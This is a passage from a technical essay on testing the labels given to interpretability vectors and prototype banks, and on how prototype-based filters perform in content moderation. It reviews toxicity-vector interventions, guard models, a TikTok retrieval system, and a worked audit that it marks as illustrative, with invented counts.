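An intervention test adds, removes or scales a vector and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts. A well-known early example is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Its probe is a linear classifier that reads the last internal state of GPT-2 Medium and classifies online comments as "toxic" or "non-toxic". The data were 561,808 labelled comments, and the probe was right about 94% of those held back for testing. (A classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90% if nine in ten comments were harmless.) The six tokens nearest to the probe's weight vector,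 by the unembedding read-out, are five obscenities and "holes".

The researchers then gave GPT-2 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and subtracted a multiple of the probe's vector w from the last internal state x at each step:

$$x' = x - \alpha w$$

The average toxicity score from Perspective API, an automatic detector, fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.56, so the model could still predict ordinary text nearly as well as before.

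This is good evidence that the vector promotes what its nearest tokens suggest, but the test was an easy one to pass. The model scores a token with embedding e by multiplying e with its last state (leaving aside a rescaling step), so the subtraction changes the score to:

$$e \cdot x' = e \cdot x - \alpha\,(e \cdot w)$$

Subtracting the vector at the last layer lowers the logits of the tokens at the top of the read-out the most, so it is close to penalising those words directly. If the words are obscenities, this will lower the score of any detector that reacts to obscenities. The result supports the label "swearing" better than the label "toxicity", which should also cover polite threats.

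An intervention also needs a control, because any large enough change to a model's activations alters its output. Liu and Deng switched off features with coherent token lists and measured how much the score of each feature's top token changed. As a control, they switched off a feature of matching size that was active at the same position but had no coherent list. Across 16 experiments in two models, the feature with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for features with coherent lists and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls. So a coherent list does identify tokens that the vector influences.

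It doesn't follow that vectors with toxic tokens are what makes a model toxic. The GPT-2 study had suggested that a training method called DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected texts, makes the model less toxic mainly by quieting a few vectors of this kind. The vectors in question sit in the feed-forward layers, each of which adds up thousands of fixed vectors, scaled by how active they are. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the idea in four models. They took the original model, set only the suspect vectors to the activations they have after DPO, and measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced:

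| Model | Vectors with a toxic token among their ten nearest | Share of the reduction | Share for the 256 vectors closest to a toxicity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 0.6% | 16.5% |

The labels on those vectors may well be right, but it was a mistake to infer that vectors with other labels don't matter. Yang and colleagues matched or beat DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and came close in the other two models, by changing four large groups of vectors, two of which point away from the probe. A search for toxic token lists would have missed those two groups.

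Yang and colleagues also found a useful vector whose list of top tokens is messy. The top six tokens for their Llama probe include "en", "kommen" (German for "come") and "iyah". Subtracting the probe still lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.335, although perplexity more than doubled.

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, found a similar gap in GPT-2 Medium when they amplified and suppressed toxic vectors. Multiplying the vectors' activations by ten raised toxicity quickly. Suppressing them lowered it by less than 0.08, and suppressing more of them sometimes raised it again. An experimenter who tried only amplification would have concluded that these vectors control toxicity, when they are sufficient to produce it but not necessary.

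Part of the reason is that a vector can have a negative activation, and then it promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list. One vector that Duan and colleagues examined has "stabilized", "helps" and "breaks" among its nearest tokens and swear words among its farthest. The list of nearest tokens doesn't show this, so printing the farthest tokens too is useful for vectors that can act in both directions. When Duan and colleagues set the signs so that all the feed-forward vectors pushed towards the toxicity probe, toxicity came close to 1, and when they reversed the signs, it dropped towards 0. The probe's direction as a whole therefore fits its label better than a search through individual vectors would suggest.

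The simplest intervention for Cai and colleagues' prototypes is to have Stable Diffusion draw pictures from one learned prompt with no other text. If the prompt for the smiling prototype produces birthday parties, the label about forced friendliness is wrong, whatever the centroid's tokens are. A fuller test would use the one-in-three design. Someone would generate the same scenes with the same random seeds three times, steering away from the prototype in question once and from two other prototypes once each, and judges would pick the set that fits the label. A guess is right a third of the time, so each prototype would need perhaps 30 rounds with different scenes, of which about ten would be right by chance. Some scenes should contain nothing that the label mentions. If those scenes change as much as the others, steering away from the prototype removes more than the label describes.

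### A record for one prototype

Most of these tests produce a single line of text, which could accompany the label wherever people use it. Here is such a record for the most convincing of the hate prototypes, based on what Cai and colleagues published:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Stable Diffusion v1.4, with prototypes in CLIP's text-image space |
| Category and definition | Hate; no definition given |
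| How the vector was learned | Centre of one of 16 clusters of differences between pictures with and without hate |
| Vector scored | Not stated; most likely the centroid, which the running filter doesn't use |
| Reference set and measure | CLIP's vocabulary, one token at a time through the text network; cosine similarity |
| Nearest tokens | hated (0.14), hates (0.14), hate (0.13), homophobia (0.11) |
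| Published label | Direct verbal expressions of bias and homophobia |
| Label from the tokens alone | Words for hatred, including homophobia |
| Agreement between labellers | Untested |
| Word intrusion | Untested |
| Chance baseline | Untested; a rough estimate for the top token is 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Stability over training runs | Untested |
| Nearest pictures | Not published |
| Input test | Untested |
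| Intervention test | Untested for this prototype on its own |

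## Using labelled prototypes in content moderation

A prototype bank can filter well even if every label in it is wrong. The system built by Cai and colleagues, for example, checks prompts by comparing vectors and never uses the labels. Nearly all the published evidence is about whether prototypes make good filters, which is a separate question from whether their labels help anyone.

### How well prototypes filter

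Proskurina and colleagues tested the simplest kind of bank, with one average vector for hateful posts and one for all others. They used two datasets of mostly explicit hate, OLID and HateXplain, and two of implicit hate, the Implicit Hate Corpus and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). They trained two small language models, BERT and OPT, on each dataset. To apply a model to another dataset, they left it unchanged and computed new averages from 500 labelled posts per class.

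The new averages often helped a lot. On SBIC, a BERT model trained on HateXplain had a macro-F1 of 43% with its original classifier and 71% with the averages. Macro-F1 counts both missed posts and false alarms, and gives the two classes equal weight. When a model was tested on the dataset it had been trained on, the averages changed the score by less than one point in seven of eight cases.

This comparison favours the averages, because they came from a thousand labelled posts in the new dataset, and the original classifier had trained on none of them. A small classifier trained on the same thousand posts would have been a fairer comparison. Still, the method needs little data. In the four pairings where Proskurina and colleagues varied the number of examples, averages from 50 posts per class did nearly as well as those from 500.

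Averages from one kind of hate can also work on the other. In a second experiment, the team trained and tested each model on one dataset but took the averages from another. Models trained on OLID kept 95% to 100% of their usual score, even with averages of implicit hate. Results varied more elsewhere, and on the two implicit datasets, BERT kept 97% of its score while OPT kept only 64%.

The team then tried the method on two guard models, which are language models that check text for unsafe content. They did no further training and only added the averages. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent:

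| Dataset | Llama Guard | Llama Guard with averages | BLOOMZ-Guard | BLOOMZ-Guard with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 64.0 | 67.6 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| OLID | 46.4 | 61.0 | 68.5 | 73.5 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 52.7 | 62.3 | 49.5 | 60.9 |
| SBIC | 52.1 | 70.3 | 44.2 | 54.5 |

Llama Guard detects unsafe content in general, so part of its gain probably comes from examples that show what is labelled as hate in each dataset. Proskurina and colleagues report better performance in every setting, but this is true only of macro-F1, since BLOOMZ-Guard's accuracy fell on two of the four datasets.

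The weakest results were for incitement posts in the Implicit Hate Corpus. Models trained on the other datasets classified only 40% to 58% of them correctly. BERT kept missing the post "White Alabama is counting on you", which contains no hostile word. The nearest tokens of the hateful average wouldn't reveal this weakness, because they don't show which hateful posts lie far from that average.

The nearest tokens could also mislead because the hateful and harmless averages are so similar. A post's similarity to one usually differed from its similarity to the other by less than 0.2. Proskurina and colleagues suggest this is because hateful and harmless posts mention the same groups and share features such as African American English. Identity words or dialect spellings near the hateful average therefore don't prove that the filter penalises them, since they could be just as close to the harmless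 average.

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, built a more elaborate filter for prompts that people send to language models. It takes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and compares it, at each layer, with an average for safe prompts and an average for harmful ones. The comparison uses the Mahalanobis distance:

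$$d(h, \mu) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

Here h is the internal state, μ is one of the averages, and Σ records how much the states vary in each direction. Differences count more in directions where prompts usually vary little. The filter turns the distances into a probability of harm for each layer and combines the layers with learned weights. Training pushes many of these weights to zero.

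The filter had an average F1 of 90.2% on eight test sets with the language model OLMo 2 and 88.3% with Llama. The best of five specialised guard models, WildGuard, scored 88.9%. The filter did reasonably well with only 1,000 training examples, and it adds almost no computation because the language model already computes its internal states. When Mistral refused every prompt that the filter flagged, successful attacks fell from 78.3% to 15.9%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.9% to 6.2%. That test used prompts from the same collection as the training data, so the filter may do worse on other attacks.

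Much of the accuracy comes from the distance measure. With Llama's last layer alone, F1 was 77.2% with ordinary distance and 86.3% with Mahalanobis distance. But this measure also makes the nearest tokens of an average a poor description of what the filter detects. Suppose safe prompts average (0, 0) and harmful ones (4, 1), and that prompts have a variance of 16 in the first number and 0.25 in the second. The harmful average has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with a token at (1, 0). The boundary between the classes, however, is perpendicular to:

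$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}) = \left(\tfrac{4}{16},\; \tfrac{1}{0.25}\right) = (0.25,\; 4)$$

This vector has a similarity of only 0.06 with the same token. The token list would describe a feature that the filter almost ignores.

*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a TikTok system that uses real videos as reference points. When a new harmful trend appears, moderators or an algorithm choose a few "seed" videos, and the system compares new uploads with them. Depending on the similarity, it can restrict a video or send it for review.

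In an offline test on 25 trends, the system used 5% of each trend's videos as seeds. Its PR-AUC, which measures how well it ranked each trend's videos above others, was 0.96, compared with 0.35 for an existing type of classifier. Again, only the retrieval system had examples of the new material. This reflects the team's actual choice, since they could set up retrieval for a new trend within a day, while updating the classifier took five days on average. For three trends on the live platform, retrieval found 96% to 100% of the videos and the classifier found 1% to 2%.

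The team also trained several embedding models on TikTok videos and checked how many of the top 200 search results were relevant in four moderation tasks. The share ranged from 9% to 56% with CLIP's training method, and from 69% to 89% with training on moderation labels. Two videos can look alike without breaking the same rule, so a prototype bank that relies on CLIP similarity may also confuse them.

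### Why good filtering doesn't validate the labels

Cai and colleagues generated pictures from the 4,703 test prompts and counted how many Q16, the general detector of inappropriate images, flagged. Their prototypes reduced the share from 21.2% to 3.8% for hate and from 19.7% to 6.1% for harassment. They compared this with several earlier methods, including ESD, RECE and TRCE, which change the generator's own weights and don't use a bank of labelled prototypes:

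| Method | Hate | Harassment | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, unfiltered | 21.2% | 19.7% | 35.6% |
| Cai and colleagues | 3.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| ESD | 3.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| RECE | 4.3% | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| TRCE | 7.8% | 6.2% | 5.7% |

The prototypes had the best overall result and were also fairly robust to prompts designed to get past filters. On one set of these prompts, the attack success rate fell from 71.3% to 6.7%.

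Shuffling the 112 labels at random would leave every number in the table unchanged, so the results don't show whether the labels are accurate. We can also learn little from the results about individual vectors, because all seven categories shared one bank. A prototype for violence or shocking images may have produced some of the improvement on hate, and Cai and colleagues never removed a particular prototype to see what changed.

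Q16 is also an imprecise measure of hate. It flagged only about a fifth of the unfiltered pictures from the hate prompts, so either most of those prompts don't produce hateful pictures or Q16 fails to flag many that are hateful. A prototype that removed blood from every picture could lower the flag rate for hate even if it were unrelated to hatred.

### What moderators can do with the labels

The labels can help with jobs that the flag rate doesn't cover, such as comparing a bank with a written policy to find gaps. The definitions of hate from OpenAI, Meta and the Singapore team all cover race, religion, gender and disability, but none of the 12 hate lists that Cai and colleagues published has a token naming any of these. The only protected trait that clearly appears is sexual orientation, through "homophobia". The other lists mostly contain words related to the United States, fire and graffiti,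 or general words for hatred.

That is a good reason to write prompts about hatred of religious groups or disabled people and see whether they match, but it doesn't prove there is a gap. Four lists seem to be missing, a prototype for a racist symbol might have no racial word near it, and prototypes from other categories could catch the same prompts. For example, "supremacist" and "zionist" are both near a "shocking" prototype.

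Labels can also reveal prototypes that are too broad, a familiar problem in moderation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of research on Perspective API, Google Jigsaw's toxicity detector, which closes at the end of 2026. In Jigsaw's early tests, the detector scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it penalised people who used reclaimed slurs about themselves and labelled replies opposing hate as hateful.

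A token list could give early warning that a filter may flag harmless text because it mentions a particular group. If "gay" or "nigerians" is near a harm prototype, someone can test harmless sentences that contain the word before the filter goes live. The list would be less useful for distinguishing a hateful post from a reply that condemns it, because the two often contain the same words.

The labels are perhaps most useful for deciding what to test first. Writing 200 careful prompts for each of 112 prototypes would take 22,400 prompts, but a team that used the labels to pick ten suspicious prototypes would need only 2,000. The team should add a few prototypes at random, because a prototype can be bad even if its token list looks harmless. It should also check how often each prototype matches real traffic, since a badly named prototype that matches one prompt in a million can wait.

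Once a test has found a problem, a bank of prototypes is easier to change than an ordinary classifier, because the team can delete or replace one vector without retraining the rest. In *KTCR*, Garg, Kavuri and colleagues (2024) instead retrained a classifier to be more sensitive to implicit hate, using a concept vector and class prototypes. In one setting, F1 on posts about East Asian people rose from 0.27 to 0.61, but AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks hateful posts above harmless ones, stayed at about 0.68. The classifier had probably started flagging more posts without getting much better at distinguishing hateful posts from harmless ones. A team that edits a prototype could mistake the same change for an improvement if it counts only the hateful posts it catches.

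### An audit of the patriotic prototype

One hate prototype lies near the tokens "usair" and "ussoccer", but its published label, "Patriotism co-opted for exclusionary narratives", goes beyond those tokens. The filter may alter harmless pictures of football fans and Independence Day parades. Cai and colleagues haven't published the tests needed to check this, so the counts below are invented.

The auditor writes 50 scenes in four versions each. One has a crowd at a football match. The second adds American flags. The third has no flags but adds a banner telling immigrants to leave, and the fourth has both the flags and the banner. The auditor then counts how often this prototype is the closest one above the threshold:

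| Version | Harmless | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Without American symbols | 1 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| With American symbols | 31 of 50 | 38 of 50 |

The prototype mainly detects American symbols. Adding these symbols produces 30 more matches among the harmless prompts and 34 more among the hateful ones. Adding hateful content produces only 3 more matches when the symbols are absent and 7 more when they are present.

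It might still respond slightly to hate. Each harmless prompt with flags has a hateful twin, and suppose that both match in 29 pairs, only the hateful one in 9, and only the harmless one in 2. If hate made no difference, each of the 11 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would be:

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{11}{0} + \binom{11}{1} + \binom{11}{2}}{2^{11}} = \frac{134}{2048} \approx 0.065$$

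That is weak evidence, so "American symbols" is a better label than the published one.

Dropping the prototype seems the obvious response, but two other hate prototypes also have "usair" among their nearest tokens. If they match the same prompts, deleting one of the three will change very little. The auditor therefore reruns the 100 prompts with flags and counts matches with any prototype in the bank:

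| Bank | Harmless prompts matched | Hateful prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 44 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Without this prototype | 41 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Without all three American prototypes | 5 of 50 | 36 of 50 |

Dropping all three spares 78% of the harmless prompts but misses another 22% of the hateful ones. The practical effect depends on traffic. If users send 1,000 harmless prompts with American symbols for every 10 hateful ones, the change spares about 780 harmless pictures and lets through about two more hateful ones. Dropping them is clearly better than keeping them.

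If the original prompts without hate also left out the flags, the flags became part of the prototypes. The auditor may do even better by learning a new prototype from pairs of prompts that both contain flags, where only one prompt is hateful, because the flags then mostly cancel out.

The auditor used the old test scenes to learn the new prototype, so testing it requires new ones. Suppose the reduced bank matches 5 of 50 new harmless prompts and 35 of 50 hateful ones, and adding the new prototype raises these to 6 and 44. With the same traffic, it would stop about two more hateful pictures and alter about 20 more harmless ones. That is probably worthwhile for an image generator, where an altered harmless picture is usually just missing a flag, but it might not be for a filter that deletes posts or suspends accounts. The estimate of one extra match in 50 is also very rough, so the auditor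 should try several hundred more harmless prompts before deciding.

If the new prototype had matched both kinds of prompt equally often, the auditor should have dropped all three and used another tool to cover the gap. If the first test had shown hardly any matches among harmless prompts with flags, the auditor could have kept the original and changed only its label.

### Explaining a decision

Moderators who review flagged content could also see the labels. There is some evidence that some kinds of explanation help them. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves et al., 2024) reports that structured explanations reduced real social media moderators' decision time by 7.4%. Generic explanations had no effect on speed, and moderators often ignored them.

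A prototype's label is the same for everything that matches it, so it is probably more generic than specific. It can also influence the reviewer. The heading "Patriotism co-opted for exclusionary narratives" gives a reviewer a reason to see something sinister in a picture of football fans. The label "American flags and football" would make a false alarm easier to recognise.

Nobody seems to have tested prototype labels on moderators, but an existing study has a design that would suit such a test. *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023) describes an online experiment in which participants reviewed tweets that a detector had flagged as hateful. Some saw only the tweet, while others also saw either highlighted words or a counterfactual explanation, which shows how changing the text would change the result. The researchers measured how well participants did the task, how it affected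 them psychologically, and whether any effects fell unfairly on particular groups. A similar experiment could give some reviewers the correct prototype label, others a label from a different prototype, and the rest no label. If the wrong labels sped reviewers up as much as the correct ones, the labels would be harmful.

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services that remove or restrict a user's content to give that user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the law or rule the content is said to break and why, any use of automated tools, and how the user can contest the decision.

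A nearest-token label can't do most of this. "Your picture matched a prototype near 'graffiti'" describes part of an automated process, but it doesn't name a rule or explain how the picture breaks it. A platform would still need a person or another system to connect the content with the policy. The duty applies to services that store users' content, so it probably wouldn't cover an image generator that steers a picture away from a prototype before the user sees it.

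TikTok's retrieval system runs on a live platform but has no nearest-token labels. Platforms publish little about how their filters work internally, so it is unclear whether any of them labels its vectors this way.

### Other ways to make a filter understandable

Designers can choose the concept names first instead of learning vectors and naming them afterwards. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) does this with adjectives such as "degrading", "sarcastic" and "respectful", which social scientists helped to select. Its Speech Concept Bottleneck Model prompts a language model on whether each adjective describes a text and uses the probability of "yes" as the adjective's score. A small classifier then predicts the label from these scores alone.

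The adjective model had an average macro-F1 of 0.685 over five datasets of hate speech, offensive language, trolling and replies to hate. The best fully trained language model, XLM-RoBERTa-large, reached 0.713. It has about 560 million parameters, while the adjective model's classifier has 76,000. That count excludes the language model that scores the adjectives, which has to answer one question per adjective for every text. The adjective model had the best score on two datasets, so readable names don't have to reduce accuracy much.

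To find out whether the adjectives made sense to people, the team showed 15 colleagues replies to hate speech, each with the five adjectives that mattered most to the prediction. The participants rated 42% of the adjectives as relevant, 30% as maybe relevant and 28% as irrelevant. The share rated relevant was 62% for replies that gave facts, but only 25% for replies that asked a question. It's hard to say how good 42% is, because the study included no randomly chosen adjectives for comparison, and words like "expressive" or "challenging" would fit a lot of arguments.

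Choosing names in advance doesn't guarantee that the scores match them. In one example, the model labelled a comment "sexist" that was insulting but not sexist, apparently because of the comment before it. The method also can't find anything its designers didn't think of, such as a hate filter's possible reaction to US soccer teams.

Another option is to train a classifier to name the vectors. *Detecting Malicious Concepts Without Image Generation in AI-Generated Content (AIGC)* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) does this for the small files that people share on websites to teach an image generator a new object or style. Each file contains one or more learned vectors, and a file advertised as a toy may actually produce gore. The paper's tool, Concept QuickLook, reads the vectors and predicts a class such as "dog", "car" or "NSFW" (unsuitable for work) in 1.5 seconds, whereas generating a picture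 to check takes about 15 seconds.

An offline test used 800 files, 15% of them NSFW. The tool's accuracy was 97.8%, compared with 88.3% for a search for the nearest vector of known class. On concepts that weren't in the training data, the figures fell to 77.5% and 65.3%. The tool also wrongly flagged 11% of harmless files and missed 20% of malicious ones. Those error rates would put the accuracy of a yes-or-no decision between 80% and 89% whatever the mix of files, so the 97.8% perhaps measures how often the tool named the right class. The F1 of 0.60 is a better guide to how it would perform as a safety check.

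The idea would carry over well to Cai and colleagues' bank. Someone could use their procedure to learn vectors for known changes to a picture, such as adding a flag, a smile or graffiti, and see which change each harm prototype resembles most. Both would be differences between pictures, so CLIP's gap between images and text wouldn't affect the comparison. A list headed "adding a flag, 0.8" would be much easier to interpret than one headed "usair, 0.16", though the result could only be as good as the collection of known changes.

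As an explanation of a single decision, highlighted words have the advantage of coming from the post itself, but they aren't always informative. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues applied LIME, a common highlighting tool, to a language model's predictions, and it marked "is" as highly relevant in one text and "you" in another. Highlighting also works badly for implicit hate, where no single word makes the post hateful.

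Example posts avoid that problem, and TikTok's system produces them automatically, because every match comes with a seed video. A moderator can watch the two together and judge whether they break the same rule, without anyone naming the vector. However, the moderator then has to look at more harmful material. Xu and colleagues' annotators sometimes used low-resolution previews to limit this exposure, and a review tool could similarly blur the example until the moderator asks to see it.
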